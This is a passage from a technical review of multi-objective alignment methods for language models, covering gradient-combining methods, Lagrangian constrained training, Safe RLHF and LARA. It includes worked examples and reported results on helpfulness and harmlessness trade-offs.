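| On helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| On harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |

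The model trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts. These cases are extreme because each run left out the other objective. They show that the final behaviours conflict, not that the gradients conflict at any particular step. They also show how far a model can move if one objective controls nearly all of the update.

Gradients can also conflict when the objectives do not. Vári-Kakas and colleagues built a two-parameter problem in which the same point is best for both objectives. The two losses start about equal, at 2.08 and 2.16, but the second loss's gradient is about eight times as long as the first's, and the cosine between the gradients is about −0.74. With equal weights, training first followed the steeper second loss, then moved slowly towards the shared optimum, which it reached after 1,201 steps. A method that rebalances the gradients took 265 steps. The second objective's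 dominance only delayed the first, but a developer who stopped training early could easily have mistaken the delay for a real trade-off.

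## Combining gradients instead of losses

In the two-parameter example, with $g_1=(4,\,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,\,0.866)$, a step along the average gradient made objective 2 worse. Other steps, such as $(1,\,1)$, would improve both objectives, because their inner products with the two gradients are positive (4 and 0.37 for this step). Methods that combine gradients look for such a direction at every update instead of fixing the weights in advance. Most of them come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once.

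### PCGrad and MGDA

PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, checks the gradients in pairs. If the inner product of two gradients is negative, it removes from each one the component that points against the other:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1.$$

Here the inner product is −2, so $g_1'=(3,\,1.732)$ and $g_2'=(0,\,0.866)$. Their sum is $(3,\,2.598)$, and its inner products with the original gradients are 12 and 0.75, compared with 14 and −1 for the plain sum. Objective 1 therefore makes a seventh less progress, and objective 2 improves instead of getting worse.

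When two gradients conflict, PCGrad improves each objective in proportion to its squared gradient length, here 16 to 1. This prevents the harm but still strongly favours the objective with the larger gradient. With three or more objectives, PCGrad may not prevent the harm, because removing a conflict with one gradient can bring back a conflict with another.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) gives the gradients non-negative weights that sum to one, and chooses the weights that make the combination as short as possible:

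$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

For two conflicting gradients, the weight on the first is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\|g_2\|^2-g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}=\frac{1+2}{21}=\frac17.$$

The direction is $(0.143,\,0.742)$, and both inner products are 0.571. They are equal because the shortest combination is perpendicular to $g_1-g_2$. Li and colleagues prove that a small MGDA step improves all objectives equally whenever every weight is strictly between 0 and 1. Among steps of a given length, the MGDA step also maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives.

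This slows progress on objective 1, which a step of length 1 improves by only 0.76 with MGDA, compared with 3.02 with PCGrad. What counts as equal progress also depends on the scale of each reward, so multiplying one reward by ten changes it.

A bigger problem arises when one objective is nearly optimized. If $g_2$ shrinks to a hundredth of its length, MGDA's direction improves each objective by only about 0.00007, even though $g_1$ still has a length of 4. Vári-Kakas and colleagues show this on their two-parameter problem, where the second loss is zero everywhere on a circle, so its gradient vanishes there. MGDA put nearly all the weight on that gradient and stalled without reaching the shared optimum.

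### Rescaling the gradients

Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), the method of Li and colleagues, tries to avoid this by dividing each gradient by a power of its own length before finding the shortest combination:

$$d=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p},\qquad \alpha \text{ chosen to minimise } \|d\|.$$

With $p=1$, every gradient has length 1 after scaling. The two gradients in the example get equal weights, which gives the direction $(0.25,\,0.433)$ and inner products of 1 and 0.25. In general, the improvements are proportional to the gradient lengths raised to the power $p$. With $p=2$, the ratio is therefore 16 to 1, as with PCGrad, and the two methods give the same direction for two conflicting objectives.

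Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on that dataset and on HH-RLHF. They scored the tests with the same reward models they had used in training. The Fast RL method adjusts the reward weights during training.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
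| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

GAPO beat MGDA on every score, and neither helpfulness nor harmlessness collapsed under any of these methods. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative, because Safe RLHF is designed to meet a safety threshold that the starting model already nearly met. GAPO with $p=1$ also beat Safe RLHF, and beat GAPO with $p=2$ by a wide margin, when GPT-4o judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 adversarial ones.

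It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from handling conflict. The table omits the obvious baseline, a fixed equal-weight sum. The shortest combination of two vectors of equal length also weights them equally, so with two objectives and $p=1$ the minimisation always gives the same weights, and the method averages the two unit-length gradients.

The paper also gives two versions of the final update. The main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, but an appendix applies them to the original losses. With two objectives and $p=1$, the appendix version is an ordinary equal-weight sum, which makes objective 2 worse in the example. The difference may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the code followed the appendix, the best results in the table are evidence for equal weights.

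MGDA-Decoupled, the method of Vári-Kakas and colleagues, divides each gradient by its current loss instead of its length. It finds the weights $c_i$ that minimize the length of $\sum_i c_i\,g_i/\mathcal{L}_i$, then applies them to the original gradients, so the update is $\sum_i c_i\,g_i$. An objective with a small gradient relative to its loss gets more weight, because a small ratio is a rough sign that the optimum is still far away. This method solved the two-parameter problem in 265 steps, compared with 319 for unit-length gradients.

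The paper does not mention a drawback of using one set of vectors to find the weights and another to make the update. The guarantee of improving every objective applies to the combination of rescaled gradients, but training follows a different direction. At the start of DPO every loss is 0.693, so the two directions coincide and the first update is exactly MGDA's. If objective 1's loss is later three times objective 2's, the weights in the example become 0.41 and 0.59, and the inner products are 5.30 and −0.22. Objective 2 then gets worse, as it does with plain averaging.

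In the experiments, this made little visible difference either way. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared their method, MGDA-Decoupled, with equal weights on the four UltraFeedback objectives, using Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The table shows how many percentage points MGDA-Decoupled added to the net win rate of equal weights.

| Objective | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.7 | 1.4 |
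| Honesty | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Truthfulness | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All eight differences are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but they are small, and the paper tests significance only against the starting model. MGDA-Decoupled improved the starting Gemma model's overall quality by 2.3 points, the only statistically significant gain in overall quality among the methods. Scaling gradients to unit length did worse than equal weights on all four objectives with Gemma, but better than MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four with Qwen. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger benefits when objectives conflict more than these four do.

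### CAGrad and its clipped form

MGDA has no way to express that one objective matters more. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method from multi-task learning, starts from an average or weighted gradient $g_0$ and corrects it. Among all directions within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, it chooses the one that gives the largest improvement to the objective that improves least. The solution is

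$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|},\qquad g_p=\sum_i p_i g_i,$$

where the weights $p$ minimise $g_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_p\|$. With equal weights and $c=0.4$, the whole correction in the example goes along $g_2$. The direction becomes $(1.389,\,1.057)$ and the inner products are 5.56 and 0.22. At $c=0.2$ the correction is too small and objective 2 still gets worse, by 0.14.

The methods are easiest to compare at the same step length. For a step of length 1, the improvements are as follows.

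| Method | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.88 | −0.28 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.4$ | 3.18 | 0.13 |
| PCGrad, or GAPO with $p=2$ | 3.02 | 0.19 |
| GAPO with $p=1$ | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| MGDA | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply CAGrad to DPO losses with user-chosen weights $w$. They found that the correction often favoured the objective the user had weighted lightly. Their remedy, clipped CAGrad, replaces each $p_i$ with the smaller of $p_i$ and $w_i$ before computing the correction. Clipping changes nothing in the example above, because the correction contains only $g_2$ and the formula rescales its length anyway.

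They illustrate the effect on a small problem with two prompts, where the two objectives always favor opposite responses. The weights are 0.05 and 0.95. At the first step, CAGrad's correction weights are 0.69 and 0.31, which clipping reduces to 0.05 and 0.31. The losses change as follows:

| Method | Objective 1, after 1 step | Objective 2, after 1 step | Objective 1, after 100 steps | Objective 2, after 100 steps |
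|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 1.47 | 0.37 | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.19 | 0.12 |

The losses start at 1.41 and 0.41. CAGrad's first step lowers both, but after 100 steps the loss for objective 1 is higher than at the start under all three methods. Clipping makes its first step worse for objective 1 than plain weighting does.

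Chen and colleagues prove that if clipped CAGrad converges, it converges to a stationary point of the weighted loss, where the weighted gradient is zero. Their argument also covers the unclipped version when $c < 1$. The weighted loss in this problem has only one stationary point, with losses of about 3.00 and 0.05, so all three methods end up there given enough steps, and the correction changes only the route and the speed. The route can matter for a real network, because there are many stationary points and training usually stops before reaching any of them, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a more balanced result. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from small batches.

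The experiments are more favourable to clipped CAGrad than the theory is. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for quality and brevity on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, where the two labels disagreed on 60% of pairs. The study compared clipped CAGrad with DPO loss weighting and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality on held-out pairs with Llama, but only clipped CAGrad also improved brevity. Across five sets of weights, clipped CAGrad had the best Pareto front with both models. Clipping helped most at the uneven weights, 0.8 and 0.2.

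The BeaverTails experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, clipped CAGrad won between 53% and 77% of comparisons with the baselines. At equal weights the range was 47% to 71%, and at 0.2 some win rates were as low as 43%. All the percentages correspond to whole or half wins out of 83, so the test set probably had 83 prompts. With so few prompts, a win rate has to differ from 50% by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The larger wins exceed that margin, but many of the others don't.

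### One controllable model

A user who wants a different balance needs another training run with clipped CAGrad. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, combine MGDA with a weight-conditioned model, which reads the weights $\mathbf p$ as numbers at the start of the prompt. Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), maximises

$$c_1\,\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf J\;-\;c_2\,\max\!\big(0,\;\mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf R],\,\mathbf p)-\phi\big).$$

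Here $\mathbf J$ contains the PPO objectives, $\mathbf R$ contains the rewards, and $\phi$ is an allowed error. The first term is an ordinary weighted sum. The second penalises average rewards that are far from the weights themselves, measured by mean squared error (MSE). MGDA's rule sets $c_1$ and $c_2$ at each step, so it always balances two terms, however many rewards there are.

The penalty lets training target a point on the front that a weighted sum would skip. He et al. show this with a simulated fisherman who can fish or gather wood. PPO on a weighted sum mostly produced policies that did only one, while MOC produced mixtures close to the requested ones. But the penalty treats the weights as target scores, which makes sense only if the rewards have a suitable scale. For example, if the harmlessness weight is 0.2 and the model already averages 2 on harmlessness, the penalty pushes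 harmlessness down.

For the main experiments, they trained Llama-2 on prompts from the Helpful Assistant dataset with 11 sets of weights. Reward models scored the answers.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.176 | 10.220 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.692 | 9.257 |
| MORLHF | 6.769 | 9.047 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.100 | 8.905 |

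MORLHF had only five sets of weights, which puts it at a disadvantage because extra points can never reduce hypervolume. The other two baselines had the same 11 sets as MOC, so the number of weights can't explain the large gap between them and MOC on humour. MOC's and MORLHF's results both followed the order of the requested weights perfectly, with a Kendall's tau of 1.00 on both pairs. He et al. report no obvious decline on weights absent from training, though all of these lay between weights the model had seen.

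### Memory and computation

These methods need a separate gradient for each objective, whereas a weighted loss needs only one. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, each gradient takes about 14 GB and four take 56 GB. Separate gradients also make reinforcement learning slower. Several rewards usually score the same responses, so a weighted reward needs only one backward pass through the network, while separate gradients need one pass per reward. With DPO, the extra time is small if each objective already has its own preference pairs.

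Once the gradients are available, finding the weights takes little computation. MGDA needs only the inner products between gradients, and four objectives have ten of these, counting each gradient's product with itself. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found this computation negligible when they trained all the parameters of their small models on a single GPU.

For larger models, developers have used approximations. Li and colleagues calculated GAPO's weights from the last layer's gradients alone, which could miss conflicts in other layers. He and colleagues avoided separate backward passes by calculating the weights from the advantages, which PPO already computes. With low-rank adapters and 8-bit loading, this let them train a 7-billion-parameter model on one A6000 GPU. However, their method minimises an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient instead of the length itself, so MGDA's guarantee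 of improving both terms no longer applies.

### Where gradient methods stop

MGDA stops at Pareto-stationary (or Pareto-critical) points, where no direction improves every objective. At any such point, some non-negative weights that sum to one make the combined gradient zero. Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto-stationary, but some Pareto-stationary points are not on the front. On the circle where MGDA stalled, the second loss could not improve further, so no direction improved both losses. Moving around the circle would still have improved the first loss without worsening the second.

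Even a point on the front can be extremely unbalanced. Chen and colleagues object that MGDA may converge to arbitrary stationary points that do not reflect the trade-off the user wants. Vári-Kakas and colleagues distinguish between getting closer to the front and choosing a place on it. One reply to the objection is that gradient methods are meant only for the first, which is still useful. Starting from the reference model in the phone example, which scores 1.33 on both dimensions, MGDA would raise both scores to 1.5, and few people would object to that.

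Another response is to add user weights, as CAGrad does. Li and colleagues sum the unit-length gradients with chosen weights in a version of GAPO. It outperformed MORLHF at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but was slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. This version lets the user choose the balance between objectives, but it no longer protects each objective from getting worse. In the example, any weight above two thirds on objective 1 makes objective 2 worse.

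The protection is also weaker in practice, because it covers only one very small step on the training objective, taken with exact gradients. A batch of a few dozen pairs gives a noisy estimate of each gradient, and a step that helps on one batch may do harm on the rest of the data. The optimiser can also change the step's direction. Adam, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues used, rescales each parameter's update separately, and its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. In the two-parameter example, the plain average, PCGrad and MGDA all have two positive components, so with Adam all three would take the same first step.

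Even when the method works as intended, a rule against making either score worse can keep training from reaching a harmlessness floor. Suppose training starts from a phone model that gives full instructions 90% of the time and the cautious partial answer 10% of the time, which scores 2.8 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness. The two scores of any mixture of the three responses add up to at most 3, so if helpfulness may never fall below 2.8, harmlessness can never rise above 0.2. Neither dimension collapses by the relative definition, but reaching a harmlessness floor of 1 would require letting helpfulness fall to 2 or lower.

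## Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

In constrained training, the developer states the level that harmlessness must reach, and helpfulness may fall as far as that requires. Training maximises one objective, $r_0$, subject to a threshold $b_j$ on each of the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_j]\ge b_j\ \text{ for every } j.$$

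A method can combine weights and thresholds. The general formulation in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) defines $r_0$ as a weighted sum of the objectives that have no strict threshold.

### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the objective, with a multiplier $\lambda_j$ that may not be negative:

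$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sum_j\lambda_j\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_j]-b_j\big),\qquad \lambda_j\ge 0.$$

Solving the constrained problem is the same as choosing the best policy against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the multipliers that make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy misses a threshold, the bracket for that threshold is negative, and the opponent can drive $L$ towards minus infinity by raising the corresponding multiplier. If the policy meets every threshold, the opponent's best choice is to make the extra terms zero, which leaves the original objective.

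The dual problem reverses the order, so that the multipliers come first and the policy responds:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; g(\lambda),\qquad g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This is easier, because for fixed multipliers the inner problem is ordinary RLHF on the reward $r_0+\sum_j\lambda_j r_j$. The closed form applies, and for a single prompt it gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r_0+\sum_j\lambda_j r_j)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},\qquad g(\lambda)=\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\sum_j\lambda_j b_j.$$

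A search over all policies has become a search over one number per constraint. The function $g$ is convex, and its slope in $\lambda_j$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_j]-b_j$, the amount by which the best policy for those multipliers exceeds the threshold. Stepping downhill gives the multiplier update, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_j-\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_j]-b_j)\big\}.$$

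A constraint's multiplier rises while the model misses the constraint's threshold, falls while the model exceeds it, and never drops below zero. Retraining a language model to its optimum after every multiplier update would take far too long. Primal-dual training instead improves the model a little on the current combined reward, updates the multipliers, and repeats, although this can make both the model and the multipliers oscillate.

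### The phone example with a floor

Take beta as 1, maximise helpfulness, and require an average harmlessness of at least 1. The reference model gives the three responses equal probability, so for a multiplier $\lambda$ the best policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^3$ for A (full instructions), $e^{1+\lambda}$ for B (the cautious partial answer) and $e^{3\lambda}$ for C (refusal). Harmlessness averages exactly 1 when

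$$e^{1+\lambda}+3e^{3\lambda}=e^3+e^{1+\lambda}+e^{3\lambda}.$$

B's term drops out because its harmlessness equals the threshold. That leaves $2e^{3\lambda}=e^3$, so $\lambda=1-\tfrac13\ln 2\approx 0.77$. The probabilities are about 56% for A, 16% for B and 28% for C. Average helpfulness is 1.84, down from 2.65 without the constraint but above the reference model's 1.33.

The update rule finds the same multiplier by repeated adjustment. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, and using the best policy for each multiplier, it produces 0, 0.38, 0.63, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.77. At the first step, harmlessness is 0.24, which is 0.76 below the threshold, so the new multiplier is half of that shortfall, or 0.38.

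Other thresholds give other multipliers:

| Harmlessness threshold | Multiplier | A | B | C | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 73.5% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 55.8% | 16.3% | 27.9% | 1.84 |
| 1.33 | 0.95 | 45.0% | 15.8% | 39.2% | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0.88 |
| 2.9 | 2.34 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.9% | 0.08 |

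The top row has a multiplier of zero because training for helpfulness alone already gives a harmlessness of 0.24, so a threshold of 0.2 changes nothing. In every other row harmlessness equals the threshold exactly. This pattern is complementary slackness. At the optimum, either the multiplier is zero or the constraint holds with nothing to spare:

$$\lambda_j\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_j]-b_j\big)=0.$$

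The multiplier also gives the rate at which the best attainable objective falls as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.1 lowers the objective from 1.716 to 1.636, a loss of 0.80 per point of harmlessness, which lies between the multipliers at the two thresholds (0.77 and 0.83). The objective is helpfulness minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Helpfulness falls by 0.10, but the policy also moves back towards the reference model, which reduces the penalty by 0.02.

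### When a multiplier exists

The dual problem gives the right answer under Slater's condition, which requires that a single policy exceed every threshold. A model that always refuses has a harmlessness of 3, so the condition holds for a threshold of 1. It fails for a threshold of 3, which only that model can meet. The constrained problem still has a solution, but no finite multiplier produces it, because A and B would keep some probability.

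The reference model's margin above the threshold also limits how large the multiplier can be. At the best multiplier, no policy has a Lagrangian above the constrained optimum, which is 1.716 here. The reference model has a helpfulness of 1.333 and exceeds the threshold by 0.333, so $1.333+0.333\lambda\le 1.716$ and the best multiplier is at most 1.15. A threshold that the starting model already passes comfortably therefore needs only a small multiplier to enforce it.

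Slater's condition is enough to rule out a duality gap if the model can represent any distribution over responses. The earlier model, which makes two independent choices, each compliant with probability $p$, cannot represent every distribution. Its most helpful setting with a harmlessness of at least 1.25 is $p=0.5$, where helpfulness is also 1.25. Without a drift penalty, the dual problem gives 1.75 at a multiplier of 1, a duality gap of 0.5. At that multiplier, the combined reward is lowest at $p=0.5$, so the basic multiplier method will not settle there, even though $p=0.5$ solves the constrained problem.

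Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, discuss a similar one-variable problem. No fixed weight solves it, and plain alternating updates do not converge. A damped multiplier update found the solution at every threshold they tested.

### What a threshold adds to a weight

At the optimum, the multiplier is a weight. Dividing the phone objective by 1.77 gives a weighted sum with weights of 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on harmlessness, at a beta of 0.57. A developer who knew these numbers in advance could get the same policy by training on the weighted sum. A constraint therefore reaches no outcome that weights can't, at least when the set of attainable scores is convex. But it lets the developer specify a required level of harmlessness instead of an exchange rate between the two scores, and training then finds the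 weight.

This is useful in practice because the threshold can stay at 1 when beta or the scale of the helpfulness scores changes, whereas a fixed weight would need a new value each time. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 raises the multiplier from 0.77 to 0.98, and doubling the helpfulness scores at a beta of 1 raises it to 1.77.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with a Lagrange multiplier on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the closest weight. They acknowledge that a finer grid of weights might well contain a good one. In another task, which limited how many of a network's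 parameters were active, finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method can meet the limit in one. The multiplier made each run 2% to 5% longer.

They also argue that stated thresholds improve accountability, because others can check them and lowering one is a visible decision. Lowering a weight has the same effect on the model but can pass for routine tuning. This argument seems right for safety requirements, provided somebody publishes the threshold and the result.

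Constraints are a poor fit for preferences with no natural threshold. If more brevity is always somewhat better and no particular length is unacceptable, any threshold is arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues recommend weights for such cases. A constraint also gives no credit for exceeding the threshold. With a harmlessness threshold of 0.2, the phone model gives full instructions 84% of the time and the multiplier is zero, so a carelessly chosen threshold gives no protection. A weighted sum would keep some pressure on harmlessness.

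Training to a threshold is also harder than training on a fixed sum. The multiplier depends on a noisy estimate from each batch, and a model that meets a threshold on the training prompts may miss it on new ones. Fixed weights don't solve the second problem either, but people are less likely to assume that they do.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents under constraints. To label the data, crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

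The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness data train a cost model, whose score $C$ is higher for more harmful answers, and here the safe and unsafe marks are essential. Rankings alone fix only the differences between scores, so a threshold of zero would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues add terms to the loss that treat the cost as the log-odds of being unsafe:

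$$P(\text{unsafe})=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a cost of −3 means the answer has a 95% chance of being safe. These readings are only as accurate as the cost model. On test data, the cost models from the three training rounds classified between 85% and 96% of answers correctly.

Ideally every answer would have a cost below zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average cost. This allows some harmful answers if enough others are very safe. Each step of the training loop, known as PPO-Lagrangian, works as follows.

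1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers for reward and cost.
2. PPO updates the language model on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, divided by $1+\lambda$.
3. The multiplier changes according to a moving average of the cost, by the rule $\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C-b)$, where $\bar C$ is that average, $b$ is the highest average cost allowed and $\alpha$ is a step size.

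Dividing by $1+\lambda$ turns the multiplier into two weights that sum to one, so a multiplier of 1 means equal weights. It also keeps the size of the update steady when the multiplier is large. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but a small multiplier recovers slowly. With a step size of 0.04 and an average cost 2 points too high, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 8% in one step, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.8%.

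Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each round used fresh answers, labels, reward models and cost models, and from the second round researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. On the Elo scale, which converts pairwise choices into ratings, it scored 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

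The human evaluation makes this stronger evidence than most results in this field, which rest on automated judges. But the fall in harmful responses reflects the whole procedure, including two rounds of new attack prompts, not just the multiplier. With the multiplier, the developers didn't have to tune a weight, but they still had to choose how strict the constraint was, setting the threshold by hand at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

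Comparing Safe RLHF with fixed-weight training isolates the effect of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus $\nu$ times the cost, with $\nu$ at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Training with the two lowest and three highest weights over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the models still improved less than with Safe RLHF.

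The failure of the extreme weights is unsurprising. The result for weights of 1 and 2 is more surprising, because a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should produce a similar model if training runs to its optimum. Perhaps the right weight lay between the values tested. A changing multiplier may also help during a short run, by giving harmlessness more weight while the model is unsafe and less afterwards. The experiment shows that an automatic weight beat seven hand-picked ones, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

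Labeling helpfulness and safety separately also helped. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but only 61.65% of comparisons when they had to give one overall preference. Two people guessing would agree half the time, so even the separate labels are noisy. Researchers checking a sample approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. PPO training on the combined preference notably improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

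### What later work confirms and revises

The main result also held on a newer model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen2.5-3B. The share of safe answers rose from 55% after supervised fine-tuning to 93% after Safe RLHF, averaged over three runs. The cost model used in training also scored these answers, so over-optimisation could account for part of the gain. A cleaner test used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The Safe RLHF model was rated less harmful than the fine-tuned one on 68.1% of prompts and more harmful on 11.5%, with ties on the rest.

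The formulation has become a standard starting point. *BSO* (2026) adopts the same constrained problem but looks for a simpler way to solve it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project and restricts the multiplier to a fixed range. If Slater's condition holds, the correct multiplier is finite, so a high enough upper limit does not exclude it.

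The revisions concern how to solve the problem and what to constrain. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) describes the reinforcement learning approach as computationally demanding and often unstable, and builds the constraint into DPO instead. Li, Ju and Shroff object that the alternating updates do not guarantee a good final model. Chittepu and colleagues object that an average cost can hide rare but severe harms. None of these papers disputes that it is sensible to separate the objectives and state a threshold.

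### Applying the multiplier when the model answers

Safe RLHF builds the trade-off into the model's parameters, so a stricter threshold requires more training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) describes LARA, a method that leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off when choosing an answer. LARA uses the closed form of the dual problem, which requires only samples from the reference model and their scores.

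In the experiments, the model wrote 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts. A reward model and a cost model scored them, and a bisection search found the multiplier that minimises the estimated dual function. To be cautious, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers as $\lambda$. For each new prompt, the model writes 20 answers, and the user sees the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.

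With Llama-3.2-3B, different thresholds gave these results. A lower cost is safer.

| Highest average cost allowed | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |

The top row shows complementary slackness in a real model, because choosing answers for reward alone already brought the cost below −3. That choice also barely meets a threshold of −3.5, so the exact multiplier there is zero, and the reported 0.066 probably comes from the cautious estimate. Near the bottom, the multiplier rises steeply because 20 samples contain a limited number of safer answers, and at −5 the constraint could not be met.

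The calibration is exact for the closed-form policy, which mixes answers according to their scores. Picking the best of 20 is a different policy because it always takes the highest-scoring answer. In the phone example, a multiplier of 0.77 gives scores of 3 for A, 1.77 for B and 2.31 for C. A would almost always be among the 20 samples, so the user would nearly always get full instructions, and harmlessness would be close to 0 instead of 1. The gaps between answers' scores vary across real prompts, so the average cost changes gradually as the multiplier rises. The table shows that the method worked with this model, but the closed form does not guarantee that it will work.

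Chittepu and colleagues compared the methods on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, scoring the answers with separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF did best overall. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, LARA best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses safety labels, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF also came first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. However, LARA's answers scored about the same with that judge whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2.

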